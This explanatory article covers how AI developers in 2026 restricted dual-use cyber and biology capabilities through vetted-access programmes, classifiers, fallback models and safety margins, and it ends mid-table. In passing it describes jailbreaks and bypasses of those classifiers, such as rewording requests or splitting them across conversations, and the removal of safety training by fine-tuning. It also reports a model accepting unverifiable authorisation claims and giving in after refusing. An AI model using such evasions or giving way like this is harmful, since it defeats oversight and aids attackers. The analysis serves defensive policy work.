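# Access controls over frontier AI capabilities, developer cooperation and enterprise use

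## What does it mean to restrict a capability rather than a whole model?

An access control on an artificial intelligence model is a rule about who may use which of the model's capabilities, and on what conditions. The company that provides the model sets and enforces the rule. Developers used to apply such rules mostly to whole models, so a person either had access to the model or did not. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began restricting individual capabilities within a model. The public can use the model, but only vetted people and organisations get its full help with work such as defending against hacking or biology, where the same knowledge can protect or do harm.

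Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in her own company's payment server. To learn whether an attacker could exploit it, she asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, to write a working test attack. An automated filter flags the request as cybersecurity work, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply, and a notice tells her about the switch. A second engineer, at an organisation that Anthropic has approved, sends the same request to Claude Mythos 5 and gets the stronger model's answer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands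 over, so the first engineer does lose something, though less than if she had been refused outright.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement some months earlier. According to its early 2026 help page *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks, while users who verified their identity could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

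When a developer restricts a capability rather than a whole model, access depends largely on the exact request. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone could use the company's public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but a request to analyse malware or prove that an exploit works might still be blocked. All of these tasks are ordinary work for security professionals. Anthropic's restrictions had been tighter in June; the system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor to the June model, lists vulnerability discovery in source code as newly allowed.

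### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A *dual-use capability* is an ability that people can use to protect or to harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request is worded the same whether the user wants to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is a harmless carrier for gene therapies, but someone with the same skill could work on a dangerous one.

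A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse plainly malicious requests, and others are added around it. A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI system that flags or blocks requests and answers of a given kind. *Fallback* means passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a class of harmful requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

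A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*. *Distillation* copies a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A rival sends the model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation, in addition to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, because a copy could circulate without the original's safeguards.

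A *trusted access programme* gives vetted people or organisations access to capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. The vetting usually includes a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a practice borrowed from banking, in which the AI company verifies the customer's identity and purpose. The company can ask an individual for a passport and a live selfie, or a business for its registration number.

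### From closed models to open ones

Access to a model comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted five years of releases into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable weights, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other levels describe what users can access. A simpler version follows, with the arrangements of 2026 added.

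| Arrangement | Example | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | DeepMind's Gopher, as first announced | Anything; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Monitor use, change the terms, end access |
| Hosted for the public, with extra capabilities for vetted users | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All of the above, and set safeguards separately for each group |
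| Downloadable weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Release a newer version; copies already downloaded stay as they are |
| Fully open | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | The same, and others can also retrain the model from scratch |

Solaiman treats the choice between *gated* and *public* access as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads. A developer can revoke a user's access to a hosted model, although users can still share a login or a screen, whereas a single recipient of downloadable weights can pass on the whole model. Staged releases can also be fragile. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

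### Why control depends on hosting

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard explanation. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives away both, but a developer who keeps it on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without giving anyone the building. Shevlane called this *structured access*, meaning a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from removing the controls by modifying or reproducing it.

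The second half of that definition depends on hosting. Shevlane accordingly divides the controls into *use controls*, which govern who may do what with the system, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which keep users from removing the use controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The paper lists what a host can do and a publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It also calls for regulators to keep frontier weights off the open internet. Many people dispute that policy, but the list does not depend on it, because a host can do these things by virtue of holding the weights.

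A developer that shares know-how cannot limit recipients to good uses, even by sharing only part of it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane observes that users either found a substitute for the missing code and got the whole chatbot, including the offensive replies, or had no chatbot. A developer also cannot take know-how back if a use later proves more dangerous than it looked.

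A developer that hosts its models can withdraw access to them. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended and later restored every customer's access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which no publisher of downloadable weights could have done.

The developer need not own the servers, as long as it can set conditions on what happens there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models through their own cloud services. If a host lacks a necessary control, the developer can decline to switch the capability on. For example, Anthropic's programme for vetted security users requires human review of automated safety flags by default. In October 2026 Amazon's service, Bedrock, did not yet support this review, so Anthropic limited the programme on Bedrock to customers with a special exemption from its data rules.

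Developers can keep some control over a copy that runs on a user's own machine. Shevlane mentions licence keys that expire, weights that work only with a secret key, and networks so sensitive that any retraining ruins them. He still calls local control an uphill struggle, because a determined user may defeat the protection and the developer cannot see what happens. Controls on hosted models can also fail. Toh and Jain note that researchers have removed safety training from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further. In that case, the provider can at least detect the attempt and close the account.

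### From GPT-2 to Mythos

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was an early and much-debated attempt at a cautious release. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications, and published a much smaller one instead. That version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Meanwhile, four universities and institutes were given early access, under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both, to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

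Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse over those nine months, but they searched mainly public forums and acknowledged that states and skilled criminals were harder to observe. They also saw that the delay could not last. One student had already replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the model, and another group published a similar one, partly to show that this was possible.

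Shevlane later denied that the release of GPT-2 was structured access. He argued that OpenAI had restricted whole models rather than particular capabilities, using size as a proxy for danger. The smaller versions wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, which made them less useful to honest users. OpenAI also had no control over a version once it was released. Shevlane considered GPT-3 a better example of structured access. OpenAI kept it on its own servers from 2020, where it could allow safe uses, forbid others and judge the rest case by case.

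Shevlane's chapter already includes the idea of restricting a single capability. A developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could try to remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away users who want it for diagnosis. Shevlane foresaw "tiered access for different types of actors" and pointed to Google's image-recognition service, which could identify the faces of certain celebrities but offered that feature only to customers Google approved. A year later, Solaiman described a general trend since GPT-2 towards closed and limited release, especially among large companies and for their most powerful models. Her scale measures how much of a *system* people can access, so two customers of the same hosted service would sit at the same point on it even if only one of them could get hacking help.

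The shift from restricting whole models to restricting capabilities was uneven in 2026. Early in the year OpenAI was already sending suspicious traffic to a weaker model, but it applied its safety checks to whole accounts and only planned to check single requests. Affected users had to join its trusted access programme to get the newer model back. In April Anthropic went back to restricting a whole model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution warranted and quoted the company's plan to develop safeguards that would eventually let everyone use models of this class. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so until June people such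 as translators and accountants had to go without it because of a skill they had no use for. By then Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* had described both companies as converging on "selective access", and OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, and users in those sessions got essentially the performance of Mythos 5. The remaining sessions were concentrated among particular users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones, so its restriction in biology was closer to restricting a subject than a capability. It did this because it preferred releasing early with crude safeguards to releasing later with more precise ones.

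Restrictions on different capabilities can be lifted separately. Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on, while its security partners had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. All these users share one set of weights, and nothing has been deleted from it. Fable 5 therefore still has the ability to write exploits. Its safeguards block public access to that ability, but a successful jailbreak can restore it.

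### Users, evaluators and thieves

Discussions of "access" to frontier models often conflate three questions: which customers may use a capability, what outside testers may examine, and how to keep the weights from being stolen.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, may need more access than a vetted customer's account provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes evaluators' access along three dimensions: how much of the model they can access, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability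 to retrain the model. Time is often the tightest limit. The evaluation group Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Capability gating makes it more important for evaluators to have access to the underlying model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a commercial product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, so someone who tested only Fable 5 would learn much more about Anthropic's classifiers than about the model behind them. Evaluators may need versions with no refusals and no classifiers, which ordinary customers should not expect to get.

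Weight security concerns people who have no permission at all. If a thief copies the weights, the developer's rules about customers have no effect on that copy. The same is true after an open release, but the developer chooses to make one. Weight security and customer access overlap because deeper access for evaluators can give a dishonest one more opportunity to steal or reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues propose technical and legal precautions against that. Still, even a company that guarded its weights perfectly could sell hacking help to a criminal with a good cover story, and perfect customer vetting would not prevent theft. From here on, "access control" refers to controls on customers and other users.

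### The programmes of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak Access.
- 7 April: Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
- April: Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which arrived with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*.
- 9 June: Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners.
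- 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1, still for vetted partners only, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.
- 6 October: the Cyber Verification Program in its present three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.
- 9 November: Claude Mythos 5.2, for which organisations apply through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

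## Which capabilities should be restricted, and for how long?

A developer that restricts a dual-use capability makes misuse harder but also takes a useful tool away from honest users, including people who defend others against attack. The developer has to weigh these effects against each other.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a guide to this decision some months before the 2026 programmes began. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends *differential access*, or shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It criticises developers for looking mainly at how people could misuse a capability, without systematically asking which defenders could use it safely.

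### The differential access framework

IAPS describes three approaches, which run from open to closed as the risk rises. Developers can blend them.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible | Early access and financial incentives for companies that build security tools for critical infrastructure |
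| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Tiers of users, with identity checks and different limits for each tier | Exploit writing for a large number of vetted security researchers, with monitoring |
| Deny by Default | Capabilities that could give a small criminal group the power of a state | A few defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | The model's owner keeps it in-house and runs simulated attacks for other organisations as a service |

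The choice depends on what the model can do, who the defenders are, and what the developer wants to achieve. To measure what the model can do, IAPS suggests a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that runs from 0, no cybersecurity skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A developer should rate a model by its highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

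IAPS judges defenders by maturity, meaning how securely and effectively they could use the capability, and by criticality, meaning how much society or other defenders depend on them. The maker of a major operating system ranks high on both. A water utility may be just as critical but have almost no security staff, so it may gain more if its software suppliers get access and pass on the benefits. The choice of defenders also depends on the developer's goal. A developer would choose independent researchers and the maintainers of widely used open-source code if it wanted to fix flaws in that code, but a national emergency response team would be a better choice if it wanted to speed up the response to break-ins.

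Even under Deny by Default, IAPS wants some defenders to have access, because it argues that a developer cannot keep a capability from determined adversaries forever. Adversaries may use an open-weight model just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. If defenders have had nothing comparable by then, attackers will be using methods that defenders have had no chance to prepare for, which IAPS calls an "offensive overhang".

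IAPS acknowledges that this approach has drawbacks. Every defender with access becomes a target for thieves, and a short list of approved organisations favours those that are already rich and well protected. The argument for it is also weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. A software patch protects everyone who installs it, whoever the attacker is, but few biological defences can be developed and distributed as fast as a patch.

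In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a later IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber important but limited in scope. They want the US government to lead a larger effort.

### Capability thresholds

Developers also set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

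A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the standard but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The Critical level involves *zero-days*, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

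- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also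 combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence of skill against well-defended software, but weaker evidence about "many" critical systems, because the examples OpenAI described come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company also tightened security during development, because a model this skilled could do harm without a malicious user.

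Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could take the place of one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

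Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model might be at CB-1 and treated it as if it were.

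Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty because the evidence was mixed. The model matched top human performers on a test of predicting and designing RNA sequences, which 57 people had taken. But when biologists worked through weapons scenarios with it, they gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. It produced few new ideas, tended to return to the same design, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

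Anthropic nevertheless restricted dual-use biology research more tightly for Mythos 5.1 than for its weaker models. It also added cybersecurity safeguards, even though it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for that field. A developer can thus restrict a capability before a model reaches the threshold that requires restrictions.

The labels are also hard to compare between companies. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in its lower cyber tier. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its foothold. Both companies restricted advanced cyber work.

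### The marginal test

A threshold measures what a model can do, but the effect of releasing the model depends on what users gain beyond the tools they already have. Judging a release by that gain is called the *marginal test*. If attackers can already download an equally good tool, blocking the same capability in a public model mostly inconveniences honest users. IAPS applies the test when it says that developers may prefer Promote Access once open models match their own. Anthropic applies it to jailbreaks, which it rates partly by how much they add to the tools an attacker already has.

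This test was central to a dispute over Fable 5. After the June launch, a report described a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The company had an interest in that conclusion because the government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5, but others can check the comparison by giving the same task to the same models.

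Critics used similar reasoning against the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses Anthropic had showcased. But analysing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it, so these studies do not show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

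### How Fable 5.1 moved the boundary

Anthropic's September tests show the same difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. Claude Opus 5, an earlier public model, found flaws about as well as the Mythos models but was much worse at turning them into attacks.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
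| Trials in which it went on to take control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Full exploits for the Firefox 147 browser engine, in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, as it had with Opus 5. It kept blocking exploit development and the search for flaws in *compiled binaries*, the form in which companies usually ship commercial software. The people who write a program have its source code, while attackers often have only the binary, so Anthropic expects searching source code to help mainly defenders and searching binaries to help mainly attackers. The division is imperfect because criminals can also read open-source code, and honest researchers often examine commercial products without the source.

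The marginal test supports the same boundary. The public could already search source code with Opus 5, which was about as good at it as Fable 5.1, so allowing this in Fable 5.1 added little risk. Allowing unrestricted exploit writing would have been a much larger step. Fallback to Opus 4.8 also adds little risk, because that model was already public.

Anthropic has also changed what it restricts by sharing a restricted model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit.

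### When a restriction pays

A restriction that passes the marginal test today may fail it in six months, when other developers have caught up. A simple model shows how the timing matters. Suppose a developer can either release a capability to everyone or restrict it to vetted users, and let:

- *T* be the number of months until an equally capable model is available without restrictions;
- *h* be the monthly harm from open release, beyond what attackers could do anyway;
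- *q* be the share of that harm that the restriction prevents;
- *b* be the monthly benefit of open release;
- *r* be the share of that benefit that the restriction loses;
- *D* be the lasting gain from flaws that defenders fix in time because of the restriction.

Open release is worth *b* − *h* each month. Restricted release is worth (1 − *r*)*b* − (1 − *q*)*h*. The difference between them is *qh* − *rb*, the harm prevented minus the benefit lost. After *T* months people can get the capability elsewhere, so the monthly difference disappears, but the repaired software stays repaired. Restriction therefore pays when

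*T*(*qh* − *rb*) + *D* > 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* = 10 and *b* = 20, and that a precise restriction stops 80% of the harm and loses 20% of the benefit. The restriction gains 8 − 4 = 4 points every month, so it is worthwhile however short *T* is, although a shorter *T* makes the total gain smaller.

A cruder restriction might stop only half the harm and lose 40% of the benefit. Each month it would prevent 5 points of harm but lose 8 points of benefit, a net loss of 3, so only the lasting fixes can justify it. Suppose defenders fix nothing in the first two months, while they learn to use the model and report what they find. They then add 8 points of lasting gain a month until the end of the fifth month, when they have fixed the worst flaws and *D* stops growing at 24.

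| *T*, months | Monthly losses, −3*T* | Lasting gain, *D* | Total | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −36 | 24 | −12 | No |
| 8 | −24 | 24 | 0 | Break-even |
| 6 | −18 | 24 | +6 | Yes |
| 4 | −12 | 16 | +4 | Yes |
| 3 | −9 | 8 | −1 | No |
| 2 | −6 | 0 | −6 | No |

When *T* is twelve months, the restriction is not worthwhile because honest users go without the capability long after defenders have finished patching. It is worthwhile at six months, but not at three, because the unrestricted model then arrives before defenders have patched enough.

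The developer does not have to wait for a rival, either. If it lifted the crude restriction after five months, it would gain 24 − 15 = 9 points, the best result in this example. In general, it should lift such a restriction once another month of repairs is worth less than the benefit lost in that month minus the harm prevented.

In biology, by contrast, a small chance of mass deaths can make *h* so large that *qh* exceeds *rb* even for a crude restriction. The restriction is then worthwhile for as long as no equivalent is available, even without *D*.

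The model leaves out the cost of running the restriction, and it treats a rival's arrival as sudden, although attackers need time to adopt a new tool. The larger problem is that nobody has good figures for *h* or *b*. *T* is easier to estimate because testers can compare models directly.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic published a forecast of *T* in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026). The company expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. In the example above, the crude restriction is worthwhile at only one end of that range.

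Anthropic wanted defenders to use the time to fix software. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching them. In the model, *D* grows with the number of flaws fixed, so faster discovery alone does not increase it. Anthropic was expanding Glasswing from about 50 partners to about 200, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

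Closed rivals caught up quickly on some measures, as GPT-5.5 had done in the spring. But *T* depends on models without restrictions, and the best evidence about those comes from open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put these models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI described the gap as preparation time for defenders. It also warned that the result did not predict how soon open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using different tests.

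Later that month, the jump still looked hard to repeat. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested Moonshot's newest model shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

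Moonshot closed much of that gap within months. It released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network, but K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform at a level comparable to Mythos 5. Its weights came out about seven months after Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5. That is slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast, although Anthropic expected "many" companies and Moonshot is only one.

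The match may not extend to every cyber skill. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. *T* may therefore be longer for exploit writing, which Anthropic still restricts in Fable 5.1, than for network attacks. But this reduction may not last, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

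For attacks on networks like these, restricting Mythos 5 now prevents much less harm than it did in June. But open-weight models have yet to match newer models such as Astra. AISI found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models had broadly held since July. If it continues to hold, an open-weight model will match Astra's September 2026 cyber skills between January and April 2027.

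## How can one model give different users different capabilities?

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference in what their users can do comes from controls outside the model. Other developers train a second version for vetted customers, or sell a product that uses the model without letting customers interact with it directly. Researchers are also trying to build models with parts that a developer can remove. Most developers combine several of these methods because each fails in a different way.

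### Refusal training

Late in training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The resulting behavior is part of the weights, so every customer gets the same behavior. OpenAI began training specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

Anthropic measured the effect of this training alone, with the production classifiers switched off. Its testers sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time when it received only the request, and 99.53% of the time when it also received the standing instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai. The grading was strict and counted some answers as harmful because they included practical details about drug use, even though they discouraged it. The model refused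 0% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects without the instructions and 0.34% with them.

The main weakness of refusal training is that the model cannot verify who is asking or why. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In long conversations, Mythos 5.1 also sometimes agreed to requests it had already refused. A developer can correct such behaviour only by retraining the model or adding instructions.

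Refusal training also has to suit everyone who uses the same weights. If Anthropic trained its model to refuse all exploit writing, the model would refuse approved security researchers too. Anthropic therefore trains the model to refuse plainly malicious work but help with dual-use security tasks, and relies on classifiers to block the public from using it for those tasks.

### Classifiers that depend on the account

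The engineer who wants a test attack for her own payment server would have her request handled roughly as follows in Fable 5.1:

1. The request arrives with her login or API key, which tells Anthropic her level of access.
2. While the model processes the request, a *probe* reads its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
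3. A second classifier, which is itself a language model, examines the flagged conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
4. The rules depend on her access level. For the general public, Anthropic blocks both prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits. For approved security users, it relaxes the rules on dual-use work.
5. Since she has no special access, the system blocks Fable 5.1 from answering. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

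The classifiers can also step in later, if an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

The two-stage design helps because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so blocking everything it flagged would mostly hurt honest users. If a second classifier then clears 90% of the flagged harmless requests and still flags 99% of the harmful ones, the system would catch 98 harmful requests and wrongly block about 1,000 harmless ones. The second classifier is larger and takes more compute, but it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

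To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble likely jailbreaks. It also added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave long tasks performed by AI agents extra weight in the training data because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to a request can depend on the user's account. OpenAI asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary account, the system either flagged the chat or had GPT-5.5 offer safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an account in Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. When OpenAI asked to run the exploit against a live website,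 GPT-5.5 declined even for the trusted account. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model with stricter access requirements, built the attack and tested it on a local server.

When a model's rules depend on the account, someone who steals a trusted account also gets its permissions. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant login for its most permissive models. Classifiers can also miss a harmful project if the user splits it into harmless-looking requests across separate conversations.

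### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this zone of extra blocking a *safety margin*.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly an attack), and undisguised harmful requests always score at least 80. A developer could stop all of those by blocking everything from 80 upwards, but an attacker might get through by rewording a request that scores 90 until it scores 65. Blocking everything from 50 upwards would stop that reworded request, and the attacker would have to lower the original score by more than 40 points instead of just over 10. However, it would also block every honest request scoring between 50 and 80.

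A margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. An attacker who gets just past the boundary mostly unlocks harmless answers that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. A margin gives less protection against a jailbreak that unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and very little against a universal one.

Fable 5's safeguards had a much wider margin than those of any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic tightened them further in July. It trained a classifier that blocked a bypass technique, found by Amazon researchers and reported in June, in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and it probably prevented little harm directly because weaker models could do the same work.

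A developer can reduce false positives in three ways. It can raise the blocking threshold, which reduces robustness somewhat. It can improve the classifier so that its scores separate harmless from harmful requests more clearly, which need not reduce robustness. Or it can permit something it used to forbid.

For biology, Anthropic mainly improved the deliberately crude classifier that Fable 5 launched with. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

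However, better classifiers cannot settle every case. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A classifier that recognises such work perfectly may still be unable to distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner. Anthropic therefore kept sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

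### How far false positives have fallen

Anthropic has reported three large reductions since Fable 5's launch.

| Date (2026) | Change | Where Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
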